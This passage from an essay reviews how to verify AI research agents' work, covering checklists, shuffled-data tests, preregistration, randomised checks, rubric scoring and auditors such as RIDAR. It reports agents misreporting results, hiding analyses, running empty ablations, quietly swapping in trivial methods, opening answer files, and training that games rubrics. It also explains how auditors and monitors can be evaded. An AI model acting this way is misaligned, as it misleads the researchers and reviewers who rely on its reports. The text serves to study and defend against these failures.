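Other conditions in this stage never led to a rejection. They require the agent to load the real data, run at least four analyses with a figure for each, and say whether its reasoning is circular. In the planning stage, the agent has to compare at least five ideas, search the literature at least three times, and state what would refute its hypothesis and what the data cannot establish. That stage produced the other 28 rejections, 25 of them for fields left blank. A third set of conditions applies to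 the drafted paper, for example by undoing a stylistic edit that changed a number.

The condition that was triggered most often makes the agent remove results from its paper. Li and colleagues call the removed analyses "demoted". They stay in the run record, and the agent has to include them in its multiple-testing correction, so demoting a test can't make the headline result look more significant. But readers of the paper don't see them. Across the 36 runs, the agents left 67 of 332 analyses, about one in five, out of their papers.

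This rule protects the headline's p-value but enforces selective reporting of everything else. If six of nine robustness checks come out non-significant, the paper shows only the other three. The rule as written would even remove passed placebo tests, because a non-significant result is the reassuring one there. The system's instructions also tell the agent to demote its main test if that test failed, and to choose its strongest supported analysis as the headline at the end. A better rule would put all the demoted analyses in one table in the paper. Even reporting how many there were would help, because a reader who learns that four of twenty checks passed can draw the right conclusion.

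The count depends on what the agent lists. An average run executed code about 32 times and listed about nine analyses. Most of the other executions were probably debugging or preparation, but an agent could use one to try a specification and then leave it off the list because of the result.

Many of the conditions can also be met with text alone. Blank fields caused 49 of the 115 rejections, and the program can check more easily whether a field is filled than whether its content is right. The condition on circular reasoning requires the agent to state whether its predictor and outcome come from the same source. This condition never caused a rejection, which could mean that none of the studies was circular or that the agent always wrote an acceptable sentence. An empty ablation with a figure would count towards the required four analyses.

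A check written in code is more reliable against fabrication, because a program can easily search the real output for a reported number. This condition fired only once, so the agent rarely tried to report a number that its code had not printed. The agent could still type a number into its code and print it, or attach a real number to the wrong experiment, which *Beyond fabrication* found to be the more common error.

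A failed test does not prevent the agent from completing the task, because the agent can finish with a verdict of "refuted" or "null". This probably reduces the incentive to game the design. Two of the 36 runs ended as refuted and 17 as mixed. Li and colleagues did not test whether the conditions made the conclusions more accurate.

### Try the check on known cases

A report doesn't show a check's two pass rates, but researchers can estimate them by running the check on cases where the right answer is known. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) do something similar for an agent's whole analysis in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They gave a coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, a dataset and a yes-or-no question, which it answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They also gave it the same dataset with every column shuffled independently. Shuffling keeps each column's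 values but breaks its connection to the other columns, so the data no longer support a yes.

The agent analysed each real dataset 100 times and its shuffled version 100 times. The runs included variations that should not affect the answer, such as renamed columns, extra irrelevant columns, or a statement that the answer was probably yes or probably no. Rewolinski and colleagues then checked whether the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50. They also measured how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlapped, on a scale where 0 means complete separation and 1 means that the two sets look the same. They accepted an overlap below 0.2.

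Five of 11 datasets passed both tests. Five failed both, because the agent leaned towards no on the real data and often gave similar answers on shuffled data. The remaining dataset shows why the second test is useful. The agent's average answer was 55.8, reliably above 50, but its individual answers varied widely and the overlap was 0.28. A user who ran the agent once could have received a fairly confident yes that the agent might also have given for noise.

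Shuffling is a good way to expose an analysis that supports the claim regardless of the data. For example, an agent that ignores its dataset and simulates one with the conclusion built in would give the same answer on the real and the shuffled data. But shuffling also removes misleading associations. If hospitals with more doctors have more deaths because they treat sicker patients, an agent that blames the doctors will answer yes on the real data and no on the shuffled data, and pass both tests. The method also takes 200 runs per question, and the cut-off of 0.2 is a matter of judgement.

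An agent could also learn to recognise shuffled data, which may contain absurd records such as a five-year-old with a mortgage. If it is careful only when it notices such records, the test will make it look more reliable than it is.

Software engineers have long used a related method, mutation testing, to find out whether their tests fail when the code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of a program and introduces one small fault into each, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. It then runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they can't detect its fault. This exposes tests that run every line of a program without checking the results, the software equivalent of an empty ablation.

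A user can plant faults in a research agent's study in the same way. To test the agent's self-review, the user could copy some test pictures into the training data and see whether the agent finds them. To test its ablation, the user could secretly replace the selection of hard pictures with a random one, so that removing the selection should make no difference. The empty ablation would still show a drop, so it would not reveal the fault.

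With enough known cases, the user can estimate the likelihood ratio this way. Suppose the user builds 20 small tasks in which practice on hard pictures helps and 20 in which it doesn't. If the agent's check passes in 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, the estimated ratio is 9. But with only 20 cases in each group, the true pass rate for false claims could plausibly be as high as 32%, which would put the ratio below 3.

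The known cases also have to resemble the errors that occur in practice. If the agent plants its own faults, it can choose ones it is sure to find. If the user always plants the same three faults, the agent may learn to look only for those.

### Commit before the data arrive

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) makes preregistration part of a test for AI agents. The agents have to replicate 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. Human teams had already attempted these replications, and 20 of the claims had held up by criteria the teams set in advance. Before running the analysis, the agent has to write a plan, which Nguyen and colleagues grade on 30 items, including the hypothesis, the data and the steps of the analysis. In its introduction to the benchmark, *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the Center for Open Science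 says that agents are also evaluated on how closely they follow the plan.

However, the agent already has the new data when it writes the plan. Nguyen and colleagues describe an easier setting, where the agent gets data and code, and a harder one, where it gets only data. In both, the agent can read and write all the files in its workspace, so unless something else stops it, it could run the analysis, look at the result and then "preregister" what it had just done. Scoring how closely the analysis follows the plan would not expose this, because a plan written after the analysis will match it.

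In ReplicatorBench, an agent gains little by doing so, because its task is to reach the same verdict as the human team. The benchmark also sets the criterion for success, which is a statistically significant effect in the original direction. An agent defending its own claim has much more to gain. It could search the data for a lucky result, like the gain on animal pictures, and then preregister the analysis that produced it. A human researcher can cheat the same way, but an agent can do it in minutes as part of what looks like ordinary debugging.

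The remedy is to withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan. One practical way is to give the agent a copy of the dataset with the outcome column shuffled. The agent can write and debug its code on that copy, then submit the code for the user to run once on the real data. The agent can't tell which analysis will give a favorable result, because shuffling breaks the link between the outcomes and the other columns.

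Another option is to let the agent explore half of the data and keep the other half for the final test. The agent can then test ideas that come from looking at the data, but the test has less power. A test that would detect an effect 80% of the time with all the data will detect it only about 51% of the time with half.

Withholding data does not always work. A language model may have read the published findings from a well-known dataset during training, so it can predict which analyses will succeed. In machine learning, an agent often produces its own data by training models, so the user cannot withhold those results. The user would have to withhold something else, such as the second dataset on which the classifier has to show its gain. Even if a dataset is perfectly withheld, this only prevents the agent from choosing analyses by their results, and the agent can still run empty checks.

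### Draw the checks after the claim is fixed

The user can choose the checks at random after the agent has committed to a claim, instead of asking the agent to name them in advance. In the earlier model with twenty possible checks, this raises the likelihood ratio of four passes from 1.12 back to 81. Even if the agent has already run all twenty checks, that no longer helps it, because it can't influence which four the user will draw.

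This also saves computing, since the user runs only four of the twenty checks. To be fairly sure of passing whichever four are drawn, the agent needs a claim that would pass nearly all twenty.

The result changes if the agent wrote the list. Suppose only four of its twenty checks are real tests and the other sixteen always pass. A random draw of four contains no real test 38% of the time. All four drawn checks pass with probability 0.92 if the claim is true and 0.53 if it is false, a ratio of about 1.7, even though the draw was random.

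Someone else therefore has to write the list. A field could maintain a library of standard checks, or a second agent could propose checks and earn credit for each one that exposes a false claim. But the second agent would then have an incentive to propose unfair tests.

The agent should not run the drawn checks unsupervised either, because it could then adjust the code until each one passes. That would bring back the selection that the draw was meant to prevent.

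### When hiding the criteria helps

A random draw hides part of the checklist from the agent, and one could hide all of it. Whether this is a good idea depends on how likely the judge is to catch an imitation. The economist Edward Lazear analysed the question in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) with the example of police who can watch only some of the roads. If the police are few and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere. Announcing the locations is then better, because at least those roads will be safe. If there are more police or higher fines, secrecy makes drivers obey the limit on all roads.

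The same can happen with a checklist. In the earlier example, the agent did better with real work than with imitation once the chance of exposure exceeded 0.3. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the judge has time to examine four of them closely, and close examination always reveals whether the work is real. If the judge announces the four, the agent does those properly and imitates the other sixteen. If the judge keeps them secret, each requirement has a 0.2 chance of being examined, which is below 0.3, so the agent imitates all twenty.

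Hiding the criteria becomes the better policy with slightly more enforcement. If the judge can examine seven of the twenty requirements, each has a 35% chance of being examined, and the agent does all twenty properly. Raising the penalty from 30 to 50 would achieve the same with only four examinations, because the agent would then do the work properly whenever the chance of examination exceeded 18%. A lab that hides its criteria but examines too little of the work may therefore get less real testing than one that publishes a short list.

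Lazear similarly concluded that school students who find learning hard do better if they know what the test will cover, while those who learn easily should not be able to limit their studies to that material. For research agents, this suggests giving weaker models detailed requirements in advance and hiding more of the requirements from stronger models.

Uncertainty about rewards can also encourage an agent to balance its effort. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer study a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier for him, while his employer does not. If the worker knows the pay for each task, he can exploit this knowledge and neglect one of them. If the employer leaves him unsure which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk will do some of both. The drawback for the employer is that the worker is exposed to more risk,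 and the approach works best when the employer badly needs both tasks done. Method requirements often all need to be done, since a robustness check can't replace an ablation.

If a coin toss decides which of two tasks earns the pay, a worker will balance his effort between them only if he dislikes risk. Suppose each unit of work on the winning task earns 2 and work on the other earns nothing. A worker who cares only about average pay expects 1 per unit from either task, so he does whichever is easier. Reinforcement learning usually trains agents to maximize average reward, so choosing criteria at random may not make a trained agent balance its effort.

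Hiding criteria also deprives honest agents of guidance. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model, for example, scored far higher once it could read the rubric.

A sensible compromise is to tell agents the requirement without revealing the specific test. For example, the lab can tell its agents that a gain must hold on a new dataset and that a review must find planted errors, but not which dataset or errors it will use. The lab needs to replace these regularly, because agents that receive feedback over many runs will gradually learn them.

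### Score items together, or vary them

How a judge combines the items also affects how much an agent can gain from form alone. If the judge uses a weighted sum, easy items can make up for a missing important one. Suppose a requirement for a good ablation has four parts worth 25 points each: isolate the component credited with the result, retune what is left, state the failure condition and show the test's power. An agent that removes the wrong component can still earn 75 points, but it earns nothing if the judge gives credit only when all four parts hold.

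*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this idea on medical questions, using the small language model Qwen3-4B. It measured coverage, the score on detailed checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. A language model judged both.

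| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, judged together with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Scoring the same items together recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and different weights recovered almost none.

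The last row adds failure clauses. Each clause names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that voids a whole group. For an ablation, the clause could say that the group earns nothing if the agent also removed the extra training. In the medical experiment, the clauses raised appropriateness by about two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Their effect was clearer in a test without training. Recommending a needless risky procedure slightly raised an answer's score under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points with the clauses.

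Joint scoring is only a partial remedy. Every version in the table that used a reward still ended far below the untrained model on appropriateness. In science, where the items ask for more substance, the weighted sum led to a loss of 11.2 points. Rescoring the same items together recovered at most 3.2 of those points, and the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Method requirements are probably more like the science items, so their wording is likely to matter too. Training the model on example answers instead of a reward raised appropriateness to 66.3, though it lowered scores on some tests in other fields. A lab could therefore try training its agents on examples of good ablations before it starts training them with a reward.

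Strict joint scoring also has drawbacks. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of the other three parts right, getting the fourth right raises its expected score by 73% of the group's credit. If the chance is 30%, the gain is less than 3%, so a weak agent gets almost no reward for learning. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all items into a single group, about two thirds of the batches of answers received identical scores and gave the model nothing to learn from. The judge's errors also add up. If it wrongly rejects each of the four parts of a good ablation 10% of the time, the ablation earns credit only 66% of the time.

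*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the items instead. At every training step, it removes a random part of each rubric and scores all answers to the same question on the remaining items. A trick that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, then earns a reward only some of the time.

They trained models with a weaker judge and used a stronger one to monitor the results. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for its medical answers peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Removing about half the rubric items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Removing 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered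 everything that mattered.

Removing items at random works less well when several of them require the same thing. If three such items each have a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar items as a block, which added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. A method checklist that lists "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" separately would need the same treatment.

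The reason random removal helps is less clear. Yang and colleagues show that, before the final rescaling, random removal changes only the size of the average training signal, so the benefit must come from the added noise. They suggest that the noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single item, but they call this an intuition. Nearly all their results come from single training runs.

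The method also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the model trained on half the items lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on the full rubric. The peaks were close, 69.8% and 67.5%, so a lab that can regularly score the model with a stronger judge could get much of the same benefit by stopping training at the peak.

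## What can a check from outside the agent's run establish?

A checker who has the run record can often establish whether a report describes the run truthfully. Establishing whether the report's claim is true usually requires new work by someone whose choices the agent doesn't control. A checker who has only the report can establish very little, and automated reviewers that read only the manuscript have accepted unsound papers.

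### What the run record adds

Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing a project's logs and code as well as its paper. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects by the two research systems they had tested, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Half of each set had the flaw. Some flaws, such as leaked test data, were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand and altered the logs to match. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged projects either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code. In both cases, they told it which flaw to look for and gave it rules for recognising it.

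| Flaw | Paper alone: flaws caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: flaws caught | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused accuracy measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

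Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged sound projects about as often as flawed ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Access to logs and code raised accuracy to 74.0% and the ratio to 2.6. The gain was largest for leaked test data, which can be seen directly in the code. The share of flaws caught doubled for selection by test score, presumably because the logs contain the runs that the paper leaves out.

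This difference could change an agent's behaviour. In the earlier example of a judge who sometimes condemns real checks, imitation no longer benefited the agent once the rate of exposure exceeded the rate of false alarms by 0.3. The auditor's exposure rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.03 with the paper alone and by 0.48 with the full record.

A ratio of 2.6 is still too low for a flag to establish that a project is flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a particular flaw. The auditor would flag 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 without it, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. False alarms become more likely when the auditor tests for all four flaws. If they are independent, a project with none of the flaws has a 77% chance of at least one flag.

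A newer model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the planted leaks left matching traces in the logs, which made the auditor's task easier. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in the logs. If an agent tried out analyses somewhere the log doesn't cover, this auditor would have little more than the paper to examine.

Outsiders often don't have the record at all, since only 38% of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined released seeds or execution traces.

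### Comparing the code with the promised method

An auditor with the code can check whether it implements the stated method. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this, tested on 30 runs in which an agent had to reproduce a published experiment, mostly from machine learning. Before the agent starts, the system writes a contract listing the published paper's claims, the parts its method needs, the datasets, the baselines and the computing limits. If the computer runs out of memory, for instance, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64.

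After the run, the system makes three comparisons:

- **Numbers:** Does the method still beat its baseline, and is its score close enough to the published one?
- **Meaning:** Do the code and logs fit the hypothesis the experiment should test?
- **Structure:** Does the code contain the required parts, connected in much the same way as in the original?

Thirteen runs passed all three. Of the other 17, some of which had several problems, 16 stopped before completing the planned experiments, six scaled something down without saying so, and five replaced the core of the method with something trivial. One agent had to rebuild a system that finds relevant documents and writes an answer from them. The part that writes answers failed to compile, so the agent looked up exactly matching text instead. Its scores still matched the target, so a reader of the results table would have had no reason to suspect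 the substitution.

These counts come from the system's own checks, so they don't show how often those checks are wrong. For example, the system flagged two runs because the agent had saved correct numbers under unexpected names. Yu and colleagues also switched off one comparison at a time. The average quality score was 44.2 with all three comparisons, and it fell by 5.5 points without the comparison of meaning, 1.6 without the comparison of structure and 0.7 without the comparison of numbers. This suggests that matching the expected numbers provides little protection, but the quality score doesn't measure how many departures each comparison caught.

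A new study is harder to audit this way than a reproduction. In four of the 30 runs, the code worked but the experiment was so small that it reached the opposite of the published conclusion. The auditor could notice this by comparing the two conclusions. For a new claim, the auditor can compare the code only with the agent's own plan, and the code can match that plan perfectly even if the plan is bad.

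### Auditing while the agent works

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) searches run records for 14 types of integrity violation, including invented citations, selective reporting and tuning on test data. One language model reads the record segment by segment and flags possible violations, citing the lines that support each one. A second model checks these, then reads the whole record for violations the first model missed.

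To test RIDAR, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 records averaging about 800 steps each. RIDAR found 83.3% of the violations they marked, and 87.1% of the violations it reported matched one of theirs. These figures dropped to 71.7% and 73.4% when the type of violation also had to match. The annotators may have missed violations in such long records, so some apparent false alarms could be real violations, and the 83.3% doesn't account for violations that nobody noticed. The choice of model also matters, since replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna as the second reader lowered the share found by 28.9 points.

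A run's record can reveal that a robustness check doesn't support the claim based on it. In one of the violations, an agent combined several image classifiers to recognise plant diseases, then tested the stability of its selection by repeating it on 40 random resamples of its predictions. One classifier appeared in 38 of the 40 selections, another in 25 and a third in 22. The agent later added a fourth classifier without repeating the test. It reported that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of resamples and called the selection validated. The test had run, but two of the three original classifiers fell short of 90% and the fourth was never included in it.

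In a separate collection of 300 runs, RIDAR found at least one violation in 299, and 13.2 per run on average. Under its instructions, the models count a violation even if it was minor, the agent admitted it or the attempt failed, so a study with violations was not necessarily worthless. The agents also had room for misconduct, because they could open answer files and nobody enforced the time limits. In more than half of the findings, the agent had misdescribed work it really did or exaggerated what it had achieved.

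Such an audit requires two models to read the whole record, and the longest record in this collection contained 2,816 tool calls. People then have to review the findings. If each finding takes ten minutes to confirm, a run with 13 findings takes over two hours to review, and at the measured precision one or two of the findings will be false alarms.

A second version of RIDAR monitors the agent during the run and reports violations to it while it can still correct them. When the agent tries to finish, the monitor holds the session open, within a time limit, to review the remaining steps. Siow and colleagues repeated 60 runs with this monitor and compared each with the original run. The average number of violations left at the end fell 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4.

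The true improvement may be smaller, because the first version of RIDAR did the counting, using the same main model and the same questions as the monitor. The agents therefore received feedback from a system very similar to their grader. About 60% of the reduction also came from citation errors and misdescribed work, which an agent can often fix by editing its text. Such edits make the report more truthful but don't improve the tests it describes.

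Monitoring also misses violations that only become visible later, such as a sentence in the final report that contradicts a result from hours before. In eight of the 60 pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the original. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those eight runs and found that the monitor had missed 85% of them. The agents rarely ignored warnings they received.

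### An honest record of an empty test

None of these audits can show whether a claim is true when its only test could not have failed. For example, if the agent with the image classifier plans its empty ablation, runs it once and reports the result accurately, an auditor comparing the report with the record will find no contradiction.

A good auditor can still notice from the record that the test is empty. One of RIDAR's 14 types covers tests that the agent designed to favour its conclusion, and the models must judge whether the method could have lost a fair comparison. To do this, the auditor has to think of the rival explanation, in this case that any extra training would have helped, which is a different skill from comparing numbers. The 83.3% covers all 14 types together, so RIDAR could be considerably worse at this type.

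An auditor who recognises the problem learns only that the ablation is uninformative. The gain may still come from the hard pictures, and the auditor can't tell from the record because nobody trained the classifier with randomly drawn pictures. Someone has to do those runs. Under the earlier assumptions, comparing five of them with five runs of the trick would be enough.

### What independent work has to change

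An outsider can change the analysis, the data or the test, and each change exposes different errors.

A new analysis of the same data can show that a finding depends on the agent's choices. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* shows this with two agents and an American health survey. The first agent had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, the second had to find no link, and both had to use defensible methods. The first reported that every additional 10 nanomoles per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

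The paper presents these results as conflicting, but the two agents used different units. In the first agent's units, the second agent estimated a score 0.005 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, with an interval more than twice as wide as the first agent's. An outside analyst who wants a null result can get one by choosing an imprecise method, so readers should compare the estimates and their intervals before concluding that a reanalysis refutes the original.

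Repeating a check on new data protects against a fluke in the original sample, which reanalyzing the same data can't do, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the design. Hullman points out that false effects can replicate very reliably, for example when a method beats its competitors because test data leaked into training or because nobody tuned the baselines properly. The empty ablation would also replicate, because switching everything off removes the gain on any dataset where the trick produces one. An outsider who repeats the agent's check on new data can therefore repeatedly confirm an uninformative result.

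An outsider can make up for an empty check only by changing the test so that the claim could fail. *Sound Agentic Science* proposes making this routine for results from observational data, which would not count as complete without the best available attempt to refute them. The agent that produced the analysis would also act as its critic, and journals would ask for a package that reviewers' own agents can run and try to break. Refutation used to be slow, but agents can now attempt it as easily as they produce analyses, so researchers have less excuse for leaving it out.

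An agent is a weak critic of its own work because it can choose tests that it expects to pass. A reviewer's agent doesn't have that incentive. *Sound Agentic Science* cites POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and limits how often false hypotheses pass. In comparisons, it did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and was much faster. But POPPER has so far worked only with existing databases, and the paper argues that choosing between explanations often takes a new experiment.

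Some fields have an outside test that the agent can't influence. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, rejects a false step however well the agent explains it. Most research has nothing so reliable. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a closed loop, in which the system feeds its results into its next round of work. In seven of them, the loop was a mechanical rerun. An eighth was claimed to do more, but had no external check. Only the ninth had external validation in the loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

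### Who chooses and pays the checker

One could go further than *Sound Agentic Science* and pay a second party for every claim it refutes, but the second party would then also have a reason to report results selectively. In the earlier model, a true claim passes each of twenty checks with probability 0.9. A refuter who can run all twenty and report only failures will find at least one failure for 88% of true claims and for practically all false ones. A reported failure is then only 1.14 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. A paid refuter therefore needs the same rules as the agent, such as reporting every test. Withholding payment until someone else has repeated the decisive test would also help.

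Auditors who want to keep their clients have the opposite bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this in a two-year trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, but chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher.

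For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The more honest audits also led the factories to reduce their pollution.

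The trial changed the assignment, the payment and the repeat measurements together, so it can't show the effect of independence alone. Auditors who didn't depend on the factory had less reason to lie, but without the repeat measurements they may have had little reason to measure carefully.

An AI auditor doesn't need clients, but a developer who can choose the auditor still has much of the factory's advantage. Luo and colleagues' auditor missed about 22% of flawed projects even when it had full records. If a developer could try five auditors like it, with independent errors, and publish only the most favourable verdict, a flawed project would get a clean verdict 71% of the time. The figure would probably be lower in practice, because real models often miss the same flaws. Still, someone other than the developer should choose the model and its instructions, and every verdict should be published.

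### Should these signals decide what gets published?

Journals and conferences could use the results of such checks to reject papers or to decide which ones people read. Hullman distinguishes two ways of doing this. Integrity filtering checks whether a study is what it is presented as, by testing whether someone can reproduce the reported numbers from the data and code and whether the cited papers exist. Passing is little evidence of a study's quality, but failing is a serious problem. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as robustness, replication or preregistration to judge how good the science is.

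She accepts automated integrity filtering but objects when developers extend it to epistemic filtering without justifying the step. She reviews 23 recent papers that link detectable signals to research quality and finds that authors tend to show software can detect a signal, then treat that signal as a mark of good science. After decades of research, nobody has found a set of signals that all credible science has and other work lacks. Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than its Earth-centred rival, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it.

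The two kinds of filtering are sometimes hard to separate. Hidden runs seem to be a matter of integrity, because the report misrepresents the search behind it. An honestly reported ablation that could not have failed passes every integrity filter in Hullman's sense, and a reviewer can reject it only by judging which rival explanations are plausible. Yet RIDAR lists such tests as integrity violations, so a journal that used its output as an integrity filter would be presenting scientific judgements as integrity checks.

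The best reply to Hullman is that journals have to filter submissions because they receive more papers than reviewers can read carefully. An editor without these signals will rely on others, such as fluent writing or a well-known name. Hullman largely accepts this and doesn't want to ban AI from reviewing. She wants developers to state which decision a signal should inform, what it is supposed to indicate and how it can mislead.

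She illustrates this with a model fitted to 100 psychology studies. A reviewer either flags a study or leaves it alone, and scores a point for each correct decision. Suppose first that the reviewer wants to flag studies whose effects are too small relative to the noise. About 79% of the studies fit that description, so flagging all of them is right about 79% of the time. A reviewer who knows whether each result was significant, or whether it replicated, can do better.

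A reviewer who wants to flag studies that got the direction of the effect wrong would be right 78% of the time by flagging none, and neither signal improves on this. Even after a failed replication, the original direction is more likely right than wrong, so not flagging the study is still the best decision.

This second result assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If failing to flag a study that has the direction wrong were ten times as bad as flagging one that has it right, the reviewer should flag any study with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. The reviewer would then flag every study by default, and a successful replication could be valuable because it might clear one. This supports Hullman's point that a signal's value depends on the decision it is used for.

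Baumann and colleagues (2026) take a stricter position and want a moratorium on AI-generated peer reviews until rigorous tests show that AI reviewers resist gaming and that their reviews are as varied as human ones. In their experiments with reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, AI reviewers failed on both counts. Hullman describes this position but argues that the first condition is impossible to meet. Any reviewer that relies on detectable signs of quality gives authors something to optimise, because no fixed set of signs amounts to quality.

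Baumann and colleagues could answer that resistance to gaming is a matter of degree. A conference could submit several versions of the same study that differ only in presentation and set a limit on how much the scores may vary. Human reviewers should take the same test, since good presentation can sway them too. The limit would need regular retesting as authors adapt. Waiting also does harm, because overloaded human reviewers make more random decisions, which encourages authors to submit even more weak papers.

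Others would make particular methods a condition of acceptance. Hullman reports that Kosch and Feger (2025) want researchers to preregister their analyses, and that Fishman and Sekeres want both advance commitment and consistent results across many specifications. They argue that AI has made it so easy to search for a favourable result that readers can no longer tell from a finished paper how much searching went into it.

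Hullman objects to compulsory preregistration for two reasons. First, using the same data twice doesn't by itself invalidate a conclusion if the statistics account for the whole procedure, for instance by correcting for multiple tests. Second, the requirement would penalise exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning.

Supporters can answer the second objection by requiring a plan only for claims that a paper presents as confirmed. The first objection is harder to answer in principle, but in practice a correction for multiple tests works only if readers know how many tests there were. Without a plan, they would need a complete record of the run to find out. Hullman also acknowledges that AI could help enforce the requirement. In a study of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration. A language model could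 compare every paper with its plan.

Requiring consistent results is harder to defend. Hullman warns that authors would avoid methods that do very well in some conditions and badly in others, and she suggests that this requirement might have discouraged early work on language models. A journal could address this objection by requiring authors to report all their results, whether or not they are consistent. A paper about a method that works on one dataset in five could then be published, as long as it reports all five results.

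Many developers suggest leaving the decision to people and using AI only to raise flags. Hullman doubts this solves the problem, because people often defer to automated advice when they lack the time or expertise to check it. The error rates give her concern some weight. If one project in ten has a flaw, reviewers who followed every flag from Luo and colleagues' auditor would reject more than three sound projects for each flawed one they rejected. Flags that cite the relevant lines of the record, as RIDAR's do, would at least let reviewers check them before rejecting a project.
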